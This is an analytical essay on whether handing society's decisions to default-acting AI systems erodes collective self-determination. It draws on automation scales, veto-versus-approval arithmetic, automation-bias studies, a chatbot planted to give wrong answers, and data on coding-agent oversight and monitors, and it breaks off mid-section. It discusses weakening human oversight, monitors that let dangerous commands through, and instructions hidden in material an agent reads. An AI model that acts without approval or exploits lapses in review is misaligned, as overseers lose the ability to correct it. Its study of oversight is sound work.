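# Human self-determination when the direction of society is delegated to machines

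## What the argument says and what its terms mean

A people has collective self-determination when its common life depends on its own judgement. Peoples have usually lost it to a conqueror, a king or a party that cancelled elections. According to an argument with roots in the nineteenth century, a people can also lose it without anyone seizing power, even while life is going well. This would happen if people let automated systems make the decisions that set their society's course, the systems acted unless someone stopped them, and over time hardly anyone did.

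In a hypothetical country of ten million people, the treasury's automated system drafts the national budget each spring, and the budget takes effect after thirty days unless parliament votes it down. The justice ministry's system checks the law for contradictions and writes amending statutes, which take effect on the same terms. The research council's system ranks proposals, pays out grants, reads the results and moves the next year's money towards work that looks promising. Parliament still sits and elections are held on time, but the last successful objection was eleven years ago, when it saved a ferry route. Crime is low, hospital waiting lists are short, and most people tell pollsters that the country is well run.

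The country is imaginary, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar one. It has less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, and its politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law is. Its citizens keep their formal sovereignty and continue to vote. Whether they are free depends on what "free" means.

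### Three senses of freedom

Someone might use "self-determination" to mean freedom of choice, which means having options. A mother in the imagined country can pick among forty schools, change her job or move to the coast. By this measure she is freer than her grandparents.

Someone might instead mean autonomy, which is governing one's own life by one's own values and reasons. A person can have many options without much autonomy, or the reverse. A monk who took his vows after long thought has few options but considerable autonomy. A man who cannot close a video feed he wishes he had never opened has less autonomy, despite having far more options. Suppose that nobody in the imagined country manipulates anybody, so that people also have autonomy in their private lives.

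Collective self-determination belongs to a people, and no individual can have it alone. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) defines a closely related idea, collective self-governance, as "the capacity and ongoing act of deciding collectively how to govern one's community", whether the community is a village, a state or humanity at large. The imagined country may still have the capacity, since parliament could vote the budget down, but one ferry route in eleven years is weak evidence of the ongoing act of deciding. The paper also holds, following the philosopher Seth Lazar, that people must be able to understand why a decision came out as it did, because consent loses its moral force when they cannot understand the reasons. Thirty days with a budget that no member of parliament can follow would not meet that standard.

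Self-determination is different from having many options. A democracy under siege may vote for rationing and conscription, which leaves its citizens with fewer options, but they still govern themselves. A well-run colony can leave its inhabitants plenty of options and a private life of their own while officials overseas write every law. An official who defended the colony by pointing to its good schools might be right about the schools, but he would not have shown that the inhabitants governed themselves. Likewise, the claim that AI will give people more choice than they have ever had does not answer the present argument.

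A reader could reasonably ask why the collective sense matters if the other two are in place, since a single voter among ten million decides almost nothing anyway. The basic argument doesn't resolve this, because its conclusion is only that people lose something, which leaves open how bad the loss is. One answer comes from philosophers who understand freedom as non-domination, which means that no power could interfere with people at its own discretion, even if it never does.

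### Means and direction

The argument is about a society's direction. To set that direction is to choose the ends the society pursues and the rules for revising them. To choose means is to work out how to reach an end that somebody else has given, as engineers do when they choose the steel for a bridge, and a people can delegate such choices and still govern itself. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022) reports a proposal to divide the two, in which people would decide what an institution should achieve and an AI system would design it. The people would then, at least formally, keep control of the direction.

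In practice, choosing the means also involves choosing ends. A system given the seemingly settled goal of cutting deaths from heart disease at the lowest cost could tax salt, screen everyone over forty or take money from the care of the dying, and each option implies a position on what people owe one another. Similarly, the discount rate, which sets how much a benefit in the year 2100 counts for today, appears in a technical appendix to the budget but largely determines what the living owe to people not yet born.

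Measurement causes the same trouble, because whoever chooses the measure in effect chooses the goal. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano lists pairs of goals in which one is easy to measure and the other is what people care about, such as reducing reported crime versus actually preventing crime, or improving reported life satisfaction versus actually helping someone live a good life.

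The distinction between means and direction is blurred, but the clear cases at either end are enough to give it sense. The blur also gives a critic little reason to reject the argument. If means were fully separate from direction, a people could hand over all of its means and keep its direction. Because they are not, a people that hands over enough of its means will also hand over some of its direction, probably without noticing. The blur does make it hard for the argument's defenders to say exactly when the people lost control of the direction.

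The phrase about rules for revising ends also matters. Suppose the imagined country told its budget system long ago to maximise economic growth and left no procedure for changing the instruction. Humans chose that end, but the people living there now would still not be setting their own direction, because their grandparents would have set it for them.

### Delegation and abdication

To delegate is to let another person, body or system decide on one's behalf while keeping the right to overrule it. Parliaments, for example, delegate decisions about interest rates to central banks and can change the law if they dislike the result. To abdicate is to give up that right or the practical ability to use it.

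People can give up the direction of society to machines without any formal act of abdication, and economists' principal-agent theory helps to show why. As Chan and colleagues explain it, a principal gives tasks to an agent whose incentives and information differ from the principal's own, and does not tell the agent how to carry them out. Every delegation involves these differences. They cause little trouble for an employer who can check the work, find a replacement and manage without the agent for a month. But an employer who loses those abilities one by one can lose control over the agent without any change to the contract.

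The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, found the pattern in ancient slavery. A Roman wanted a slave clever enough to be useful and also wanted him obedient, and Wiener thought that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. Often, he supposed, a clever Greek philosopher must have directed the actions of the duller Roman who owned him. The title of ownership never moved. (As history this is a guess, and Wiener offers no case. As a picture of delegation turning into abdication it is hard to improve on.)

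*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) collects published statements of what it would mean to control AI, and one of them covers both distinctions. Under this principle, people decide whether an AI system may make a decision, and on what terms, and the system then works towards "human-chosen objectives". Choosing the objectives lets people set the direction, and choosing whether to delegate guards against abdication. The imagined country followed this principle when it set up its systems. But the principle doesn't address whether people keep these choices over time. People who could choose freely in the first year may be unable to choose again in the thirtieth.

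### The five premises

With the terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. A people governs itself only if its direction depends on its own judgement.
2. Where a system acts by default, direction depends on the system wherever people do not intervene.
3. People will intervene less and less.
4. At some point they can no longer take the power back.
5. The people has then lost its self-determination, whether or not anyone chose this and whether or not the results are good.

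Premise 1 states only a necessary condition. Most democrats will accept it, at least until they ask what "depends" means. A taxi passenger who knows the city and is watching the road may say nothing because the driver is taking a sensible route, but she would speak up at a wrong turn. The route depends on her judgement in the sense that it would have been different had she judged differently. In another sense it depends on the driver, who works it out. If she falls asleep, it depends on her in neither sense.

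This matters for premise 2, that direction depends on the system wherever people do not intervene. If people are paying attention and are content, their silence is itself a judgement, and the premise looks too strong. It becomes plausible when people are silent because they have stopped paying attention or cannot understand what they see. So premise 3 should mean that attention and understanding will decline. A fall in the number of objections would not establish that, since it could just as well mean that the system has learned what people want. The imagined country has a veto rule, under which the system proceeds unless a human says no in time. An approval rule would at least require someone to say yes before the system proceeds.

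Premise 3 is a forecast, and premise 4 is partly one. Premise 4 concerns the power of recall, which is the practical ability to take back delegated authority without the consent or help of whoever holds it. A people that neglects its politics for a decade has been careless, but it still governs itself if paying attention again is enough to change course. Anyone who accepts premises 1 to 3 but rejects premise 4 is left with the milder conclusion that people have stopped using a power they still have.

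Premise 5 is a conclusion, but it also contains two further claims that need defending. The first is that the loss does not depend on how it came about. Chan and colleagues insist that ceding power to such systems is not inevitable and would result from collective human decisions. That is compatible with premise 5, since each ministry may have chosen its own system while nobody chose the combined result. A harder case is a people that knowingly votes to hand over everything. The second claim is that good results do not make up for the loss. Many sensible people will object to this, and it is the part of the argument political philosophers have most to say about.

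Nowhere do the premises assume that the systems malfunction, disobey or want anything. They may do exactly what people told them to do.

### Where the argument came from

The oldest version of the argument is Samuel Butler's half-joking letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863). Butler predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably live better for it. He saw more men every day spending their lives tending machines. He proposed destroying every machine at once, and added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. The letter contains most of premises 3, 4 and 5. Its last inference is too quick, though, because being unable to do without something amounts to subjection only if the thing also makes decisions. No modern city could destroy its sewers, for example, but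 that doesn't make the city subject to them.

Wiener noted that the machines of Butler's day involved only power, whereas those of 1960 had begun to do some thinking and communicating. He pointed to programs that could beat their own programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He also added the problem of speed, because people may be free in theory to criticise a machine but do so long after it could make any difference. Having a switch is not enough either. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he receives no signal of how his body is placed. Whittlestone and Clarke cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading with too little oversight produced a trillion-dollar fall in the stock market in about 36 minutes.

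Christiano shifted the worry from single machines to the course of a whole society. He wrote that people now steer events by thinking and talking about the future they want, but that this force will weaken relative to automated reasoning that trial and error has refined to pursue measurable goals. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. He was describing what happens if researchers fail at intent alignment, which means building systems that try to do what their users want. The five premises do not assume this failure, so his essay only partly supports them. Two years later, on the podcast AXRP (2021), he imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion artificial "employees" and said they could not go back, both because they would have no other options and because the system could stop them. The first reason does not require ill will from the machines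 and is the more useful one for premise 4.

Butler thought machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to build and repair them. Kulveit and colleagues take much the same view of existing institutions, which they say serve people largely because they need human labour and thought. If AI removes that need, they expect gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a plot or a sudden leap in what the machines can do. They think this could end in human extinction. The conclusion of the five premises is much weaker. It would already be true of the country with the short waiting lists if its parliament could no longer vote down the budget and have that vote take effect.

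## Systems that act unless someone stops them

Premise 2, that direction depends on the system wherever people do not intervene, rests on a rule of procedure. The imagined country's parliament is as free to reject the budget under its veto rule as it would be under an approval rule. The two rules differ only in what happens when parliament does nothing, but that difference can matter a great deal because parliaments, like people in general, do nothing about most things.

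### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and how performance depends on the degree of automation. At the time, people tended to regard a system as either automated or not. According to Sheridan's later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, he and Verplank proposed a scale of levels of automation to counter this notion. A slightly simplified version of the scale follows.

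1. The human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the human may ignore.
4. The computer selects an action, and the human decides whether to do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the human in time to stop it.
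7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the human afterwards.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the human only if the human asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and tells the human only if it determines that the human should know.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell anyone.

Between levels 5 and 6, the operator goes from approving actions to vetoing them, so if the operator falls asleep, the computer carries out every action instead of none. The computer may run the same software and pick the same action at both levels, so an organisation can move from level 5 to level 6 by changing a setting. The imagined country's budget is at level 6. From level 7 upwards, people can at best undo an action afterwards, and from level 9 they may never find out that it happened.

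Critics complained that the scale did not tell designers which level to choose, though it was never meant to. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) raises a deeper problem by treating automation and human control as two separate scales and arguing that designers should seek high levels of both. A lift, for instance, does all the lifting, but its passengers choose the floor. If Shneiderman is right, a high level of automation does not show that people have lost control of anything. Premise 2 still holds, because it concerns systems that select what to do, and in the imagined country no person makes that selection. But anyone applying the premise to a real system has to ask what the system selects, as well as whether it waits for approval.

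### What each rule costs

Suppose a system proposes 10,000 actions in a year. People would reject 2% of them, or 200, if they examined them all properly, but they only have time to review 5% of the actions, chosen at random. Reviewers catch 60% of the bad actions they see and never reject a good one.

Suppose a system proposes 10,000 actions, 200 of them bad. Reviewers check 500, which include 10 bad ones, and stop 6 of those. Under a veto rule, the other 194 bad actions go ahead, along with all 9,800 good ones. Under an approval rule, the reviewers still let 4 bad actions through, but the 9,500 actions they didn't check never happen because nobody approved them. Of these, 190 were bad and 9,310 were things people wanted.

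To generalise, let *N* be the number of proposed actions, *b* the share that people would reject, *r* the share they review and *c* the share of bad actions that a review catches.

| | Veto rule | Approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted actions that go ahead | *Nb*(1 − *rc*) = 194 | *Nbr*(1 − *c*) = 4 |
| Wanted actions that go ahead | *N*(1 − *b*) = 9,800 | *N*(1 − *b*)*r* = 490 |
| Wanted actions that never happen | 0 | *N*(1 − *b*)(1 − *r*) = 9,310 |

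The reviewers do identical work under both rules, so the outcomes differ only in what becomes of the actions that nobody looks at. An organisation that switches from approval to veto releases all of those at once, and for each unwanted action it gets (1 − *b*)/*b* wanted ones, which here is 49. If a wanted action brings a benefit *v* and an unwanted one does harm *h*, the veto rule comes out ahead whenever

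*h*/*v* < (1 − *b*)/*b*.

Neither *r* nor *c* appears in this condition. Better reviewers stop more bad actions under both rules, but this doesn't strengthen the case for approval over veto. The quality of the system does affect the choice. If people would reject only 0.2% of its proposals, the organisation gets 499 wanted actions for each unwanted one, and approval is worth keeping only if an unwanted action does about 500 times as much harm as a wanted one does good. The case for letting the system run therefore gets stronger as the system improves, and even careful, diligent people can find it persuasive. With the same software and staff, an office that uses the approval rule gets 494 things done in a year, while a competitor that uses the veto rule gets 9,994 done.

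The office could keep its approval rule and review everything, but it would need twenty times as many reviewers. Even then, 80 bad actions would get through, as many as under a veto rule with full review. A manager who sees these figures will probably either adopt the veto rule or tell the existing reviewers to work twenty times faster.

The condition also gives some support to requiring approval. The harm *h* is an average that one irreversible disaster can dominate, which is a good reason to require human approval before a missile launch even if the system is nearly always right. The condition assumes that whoever gains *v* suffers *h*, but an agency may save money by acting by default while the public suffers from its errors. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, welfare recipients had to disprove debts that a computer had calculated.

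Reviewers who know where trouble is likely can also do better than picking at random. If their 5% contains half of all the bad actions, they stop 60 of the 200. If it contains all of them, they stop 120, as many as if they had reviewed everything. In general, *Nb*(1 − *sc*) bad actions go ahead under a veto rule, where *s* is the share of bad actions that falls within the reviewed sample. A small amount of targeted review can therefore stop as many bad actions as a much larger amount of random review. But someone has to know which actions to review, and if the system itself flags the doubtful cases, the reviewers depend on it for that as well.

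In this example, people disapprove of 2% of what the system does, but under the veto rule they object to only 6 actions in 10,000. An observer who took silence for agreement would therefore conclude that they disapprove of 0.06%. Rousseau counted a people's silence as consent if they were free to object, but here people are silent about 9,500 actions because they have not seen them.

None of this yet shows that control of the society's direction has passed from people to the system. The 194 bad actions may roughly cancel out if they are scattered mistakes, some too generous and some too mean. But if they all follow from one assumption, such as a discount rate that people would have rejected had they noticed it, they push the same way every year. Premise 2 requires this second case, which is more likely with one system than with five hundred clerks, who would have disagreed with one another.

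### How far defaults decide outcomes

In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), the psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein found that defaults matter even when people consider the choice directly. They asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When respondents had to opt in, 42% did. When they had to opt out, 82% stayed in, and when there was no default, 79% said yes. National consent rates differed even more, at 12% in Germany, where people had to opt in, and 99.98% in Austria, where consent was presumed.

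Much of Austria's 99.98% consent rate for organ donation must come from people who said nothing because they never considered the question. Premise 2 is about this kind of silence.

Actual donations moved much less. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that opt-out rules raised them by about 16%, and Arshad, Anderson and Sharif (2019), who compared 35 countries, found no significant difference in deceased donation between opt-out and opt-in systems. Doctors often still ask the family, and hospitals need staff and equipment before they can act on anyone's consent. These extra steps limit what the organ studies can show about defaults. A treasury system that pays out the money itself has few such steps, so its default is more likely to decide the outcome.

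*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) later combined 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants in total. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for behavioural research, though effects varied widely between studies. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) covered more than 200 studies of nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations, and defaults were among the strongest nudges.

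In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) then reanalysed the second data set. Journals prefer striking results, so studies that find no effect often go unpublished, and the average of the published ones is too high. After correcting for this bias, Maier and colleagues estimated the average effect of all nudges at 0.04, with an interval that extended down to zero. For changes to the structure of a choice, the group that includes defaults, they found the evidence inconclusive.

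The figure of 0.68 is therefore probably too high. It is unclear by how much, because the average combines defaults with reminders and food labels, and Maier and colleagues allowed that some nudges may well work. Premise 2 is compatible with a modest effect because it only requires people to leave defaults alone often, and the arithmetic above gives 194 unwanted actions without assuming any default effect in the psychological sense. A better reason for caution is that most of this research concerns individuals choosing things like pensions or meals for themselves. The findings may not apply to a parliament, which has staff and an opposition with a motive to find something wrong with the budget.

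### Why people leave the veto unused

A member of parliament who does open the budget still has to notice what is wrong with it and trust her own judgement over the system's. *Supervisory Control Systems* (National Research Council, 1983) described a growing class of jobs in which operators have great responsibility and very little to do. People are bad at such jobs. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand for an occasional double jump and found that they missed more jumps after the first half hour. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discussed how automation may expand the problems with the human operator instead of removing them, partly because people who seldom do a job lose the skill to do it.

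Psychologists call one of these problems automation bias, the tendency of people to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for information themselves. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss something because the aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow the aid against other evidence. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task with gauges that were always right. Half the students also had an aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for those who had only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, about 65% followed it, although the gauges contradicted it.

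Students in a simulator have little at stake, but soldiers have made similar errors. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

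The first of the two shootings required human approval, while the second happened under a system that would fire unless someone stopped it. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the first crew had to authorise the launch, and did. The second battery was in automatic mode, and it fired when an officer ordered the launchers to readiness against what looked like an incoming missile. The British board of inquiry found that the first crew had about a minute to decide, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited. A task force of the US Defense Science Board (2005) concluded that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That makes sense under a heavy missile attack, when delay can be fatal, but here there were thousands of friendly aircraft in the sky and few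 enemy missiles. The approval rule did not save the Tornado, because a person who has only a minute to decide and is used to trusting the system can approve a launch almost automatically.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments on whether people defer in the same way to present-day AI when they have no one-minute time limit. Participants answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer and a right answer that takes some thought. Some participants could consult a chatbot beside the question. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the right answer on some puzzles and to argue confidently for the tempting wrong answer on others.

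In the first experiment, with 359 participants, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People who had it got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% right when it was faulty. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles and followed 79.8% of the wrong answers it gave them. They were also more confident than the group without it (77% against 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", a habit of adopting the machine's answer as one's own with hardly any scrutiny. They distinguish it from automation bias, which is narrower and concerns particular errors.

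The 79.8% figure overstates how much people deferred to the chatbot. Its faulty answers were the ones that intuition suggests anyway, and people without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so some of those who "followed" it would have made the same mistake alone. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the chatbot's influence, and it shows a serious but much smaller effect.

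The other two experiments tested what might change the habit. In the second, which had 485 participants, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered accuracy in general but made little difference to how often people followed faulty advice. About a third of the participants used the chatbot once or never, and its errors barely affected them. In the third, which had 450 participants, those who received a bonus for each right answer and immediate feedback rejected faulty advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the rest. They still got only 45.5% of the puzzles right when the chatbot was faulty, while people with the same incentives got 64.2% right without the chatbot.

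In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw said that the experiments demonstrated the effect clearly but did not show how people use AI in ordinary life. He added that surrender is not always irrational, since AI improves judgement in many settings. That seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who hopes to break the habit by telling people to think harder. Someone whose assistant is right 98% of the time does well to follow it, but if she always does, she won't catch the other 2% of cases. The puzzles also required participants to type in an answer, whereas under a veto rule the AI's answer would have stood if they did nothing.

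### What users of coding agents do

Programmers now supervise AI systems for much of the working day, and the companies that run these systems can count how often the programmers step in. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is a coding agent that reads files, writes code and runs commands for the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent originally asked by default for approval before every file change and every command, which is level 5 on the old scale. Users could switch to full auto-approval, under which the agent carries on unless they interrupt it.

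Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported that new users ran about 20% of their sessions on full auto-approval, while users who had completed around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop), compared with about 5% for new users.

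On one reading, human oversight is declining. The users who know the agent best are the most likely to stop checking each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* pointed out that even they leave more than 90% of turns alone. Other figures in the February study fit this reading. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Among outside customers, humans were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where more oversight might be desirable.

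Anthropic favours another reading, that oversight is becoming more selective. New users approve every step, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Staff interventions fell while the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, so there may have been less to correct. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, gives some independent reason to consider forms of oversight other than the veto. It distinguishes auditing an agent's work afterwards and monitoring it live from "steering", in which users set the task, limits and permissions before the agent starts. Steering well may leave users with less to veto, but the report finds that all three are necessary and that each has limits.

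The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence for selective oversight than it looks. A user who approves each action can stop one by refusing it, but a user on auto-approval has to interrupt, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic concedes, and people who reach 750 sessions within a few months were probably unusual from the start. Not every interruption is an objection, either. Anthropic classified 32% of interruptions as supplying missing context or a correction, 17% as responses to an agent that was slow or doing too much, and only 5% as changes to the request.

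Figures from later in the year suggest that each reading is right about a different kind of decision. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Each user message led to about ten actions by the agent. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of requests for permission to take a single step, but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Users have handed over the means but kept much of the direction, at least in programming, where they can run the code and see whether it works.

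Their attention to single steps is very poor. For the August report, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one permission request had been swapped for a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. The worked example used a catch rate of 60% for bad actions. If an organisation kept its approval rule and its staff reviewed all 10,000 actions as poorly as the testers did late in a session, 190 of the 200 bad actions would go ahead with formal human approval, almost exactly as many as under the veto rule.

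Anthropic responded by making "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August. In this mode, a second automated system checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. It blocked 89% of the commands in the test. Users could choose another setting, but those who had never chosen one got the new default, so the company changed how closely people supervise a machine by changing a default. Anthropic also reported that business customers on auto mode submitted about 25% more finished pieces of code, which gives companies a commercial reason to adopt the veto rule.

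The comparison calls for some care, since Anthropic sells the product and paid for the test. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep anyone safe. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the new mode resists attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads.

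The experiment doesn't settle the dispute about experienced users, because the dangerous command appeared in a permission request that testers had to accept or reject. Testing whether experienced users step in when it matters would require planting such commands in sessions that run without permission requests and counting how many the users stop in time.

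## How many separate delegations add up to a loss of control

A programmer who has stopped reading permission requests can start again tomorrow, but Premise 3 concerns a whole society in which people intervene less and less. The usual explanation is that each office, company and household hands over its own decisions for reasons that are good enough locally, and nobody is in charge of how much is handed over in total. This explanation doesn't require millions of people to grow careless together, which would be strange.

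### Votes, purchases and dependence

Kulveit and colleagues claim that economies, cultures and states give people roughly what they want, but that nothing guarantees this. Two things keep it so. One is explicit control, which people exercise when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose one brand of coffee over another. The other is implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need people's work, taxes, consent or attention. A government that wants engineers will build schools even if no voter asks for them. They suspect that for states, implicit alignment may matter more than elections. It is also hard to notice because nobody has seen a society without it.

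The imagined country's government could lose its financial reason to look after its citizens. Suppose its treasury raises 100 billion crowns a year, 90 billion from people's wages and spending and 10 billion from company profits. A government that neglects schools and hospitals will eventually collect less, and a general strike that stops wages and spending for a month costs the treasury 7.5 billion. Thirty years later, AI systems do most of the work. The treasury still raises 100 billion, but 85 billion comes from the profits of the companies that run those systems and only 15 billion from wages and spending. The same strike now costs it 1.25 billion, and the government could close half the universities with little effect on revenue. The constitution hasn't changed and citizens have the same votes, but ministers have lost most of their financial reason to keep citizens healthy, educated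 and content.

The state also depends on people to enforce its decisions. A government whose police and soldiers come from the general population cannot anger that population too much, and individual officers can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated surveillance and weapons to weaken both limits.

Kulveit and colleagues' main evidence about taxes comes from rentier states, which get much of their income from sources such as oil and so depend less on their citizens. They say that people in these states pay little tax and engage less in politics, and that the government can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. The comparison gives their argument some support, but Norway has grown rich on oil and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found any. A state that no longer needs its people's money may still serve them. Dependence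 also doesn't guarantee good treatment, since slave owners depended on their slaves. It protects people only if they can withhold what others need from them.

In the economy, replacing workers with AI weakens both kinds of influence. American workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Workers who are replaced can no longer threaten to strike, and unless they find other income, they have less money with which to reward or punish any company. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, which is all the five premises require, people live well on dividends or a state income while machines make a growing share of economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI companies outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to buy necessities even as measured economic output grows rapidly.

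The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas used to need people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruined the communities that held it tended to die out with them. If AI systems can write, spread and respond to cultural works themselves, that limit weakens. People might still produce more art than ever. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this situation to many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have new tools and wider audiences for their traditions but little influence over the states they live in.

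### Why one domain may fail to rescue another

People who lose power in one of these domains can try to recover it through another, but this can make them more dependent there. If they lose their wages, for instance, they can vote for a share of the profits. In the imagined country, parliament taxes the AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This policy is sensible and may be the best available, but it makes citizens rely more on the state at a time when the state relies less on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden. They see the same risk in asking the state to protect people from harmful machine-made culture, because a government with that power can also decide what its critics may publish.

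The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape laws and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing people will have similar reasons to lobby. But governments have also used their power over companies to ban child labour and break up monopolies. So the fact that the domains affect one another is no reason to expect things to get worse. Kulveit and colleagues' argument also depends on the claim that similar incentives push towards replacing people in all three domains at once.

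### Ten organisations

These incentives can produce a result that nobody wants. Ten organisations in the imagined country each consider handing their decisions to an AI system. Each would gain 3 by doing so, in whatever unit it cares about, but would stop training and employing people who understand the work. All ten rely on the same pool of these people when a system fails or needs checking, so each delegation takes 0.5 from each of the ten, including the one that delegates.

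An organisation that delegates alone gains 3 and loses 0.5, so it ends up 2.5 ahead. If all ten organisations delegate, each still gains 3 but loses 0.5 for every delegation, or 5 in total, and ends up 2 worse off.

| Organisations that delegate | Result for each that delegates | Result for each that refrains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | −2 |
| 7 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| 10 | −2 | n/a |

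The first organisations to delegate do well, which makes delegation look like a success. By the time seven have delegated, everyone is worse off than at the start. But an organisation that stopped delegating on its own would lose another 2.5, so its managers could understand the whole table and still be right to delegate.

In general, let *n* organisations each gain *g* from delegating, and let each delegation cost every organisation *c*. Delegating pays for each one, whatever the others do, if *g* > *c*. All of them end up worse off than if none had delegated if *g* < *nc*. The trap exists when both hold:

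*c* < *g* < *nc*.

Here that is 0.5 < 3 < 5. The range widens with more organisations, because each bears a smaller share of the damage it does.

A charge of more than 2.5 on each delegation would break the trap by making refraining the better choice. An agreement to refrain would also work, even if it didn't include everyone. If seven organisations refrain while three delegate, the seven end at −1.5 each, which is better than the −2 they would get if all ten delegated. Six would only break even, since an agreement needs more than *g*/*c* members to improve on −2. However, the three outsiders end at 1.5 each, so every member would prefer to be an outsider.

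If the same choice comes up every year, the organisations might manage without a formal agreement. Each could refrain from delegating as long as all the others did, and delegate permanently once any of them stopped refraining. An organisation that delegated first would gain 2.5 in the first year and lose 2 in every later year, so it does better by refraining if it values a gain next year at more than about 56% of the same gain this year. That condition is fairly easy to meet, but the others also have to notice the breach. They would notice if a ministry dismissed its whole staff, but probably not if it changed one approval rule to a veto rule in its software settings.

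Governments can impose charges and enforce agreements, and they have some easy places to start. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers pay social contributions and follow safety rules for human workers but face few comparable costs for AI, so part of the gain of 3 comes from policy. But the treasury now gets 85 of its 100 billion from AI profits. A charge high enough to stop delegation would raise no revenue and would reduce those profits.

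The numbers also depend on debatable assumptions. If part of the 3 comes from customers won from rivals, that part disappears once the rivals delegate too, and everyone ends below −2. If the shared cost is only 0.2, everyone ends at +1 and there is no trap, but all ten still delegate, because delegation spreads whenever *g* > *c*. This case is closer to the imagined country, where life is going well. It also fits premise 3 better, since people can lose their influence through a series of choices that made every organisation richer. If the cost falls mainly on citizens who belong to none of the ten, the organisations have no reason to agree on restraint.

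### Whether people lose the skill to intervene

The shared harm in the example is the loss of people who understand the work. The best-known evidence that AI causes this comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. After that, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether the software was used, so doctors who had grown used to it also worked without it. The 19 doctors were very experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

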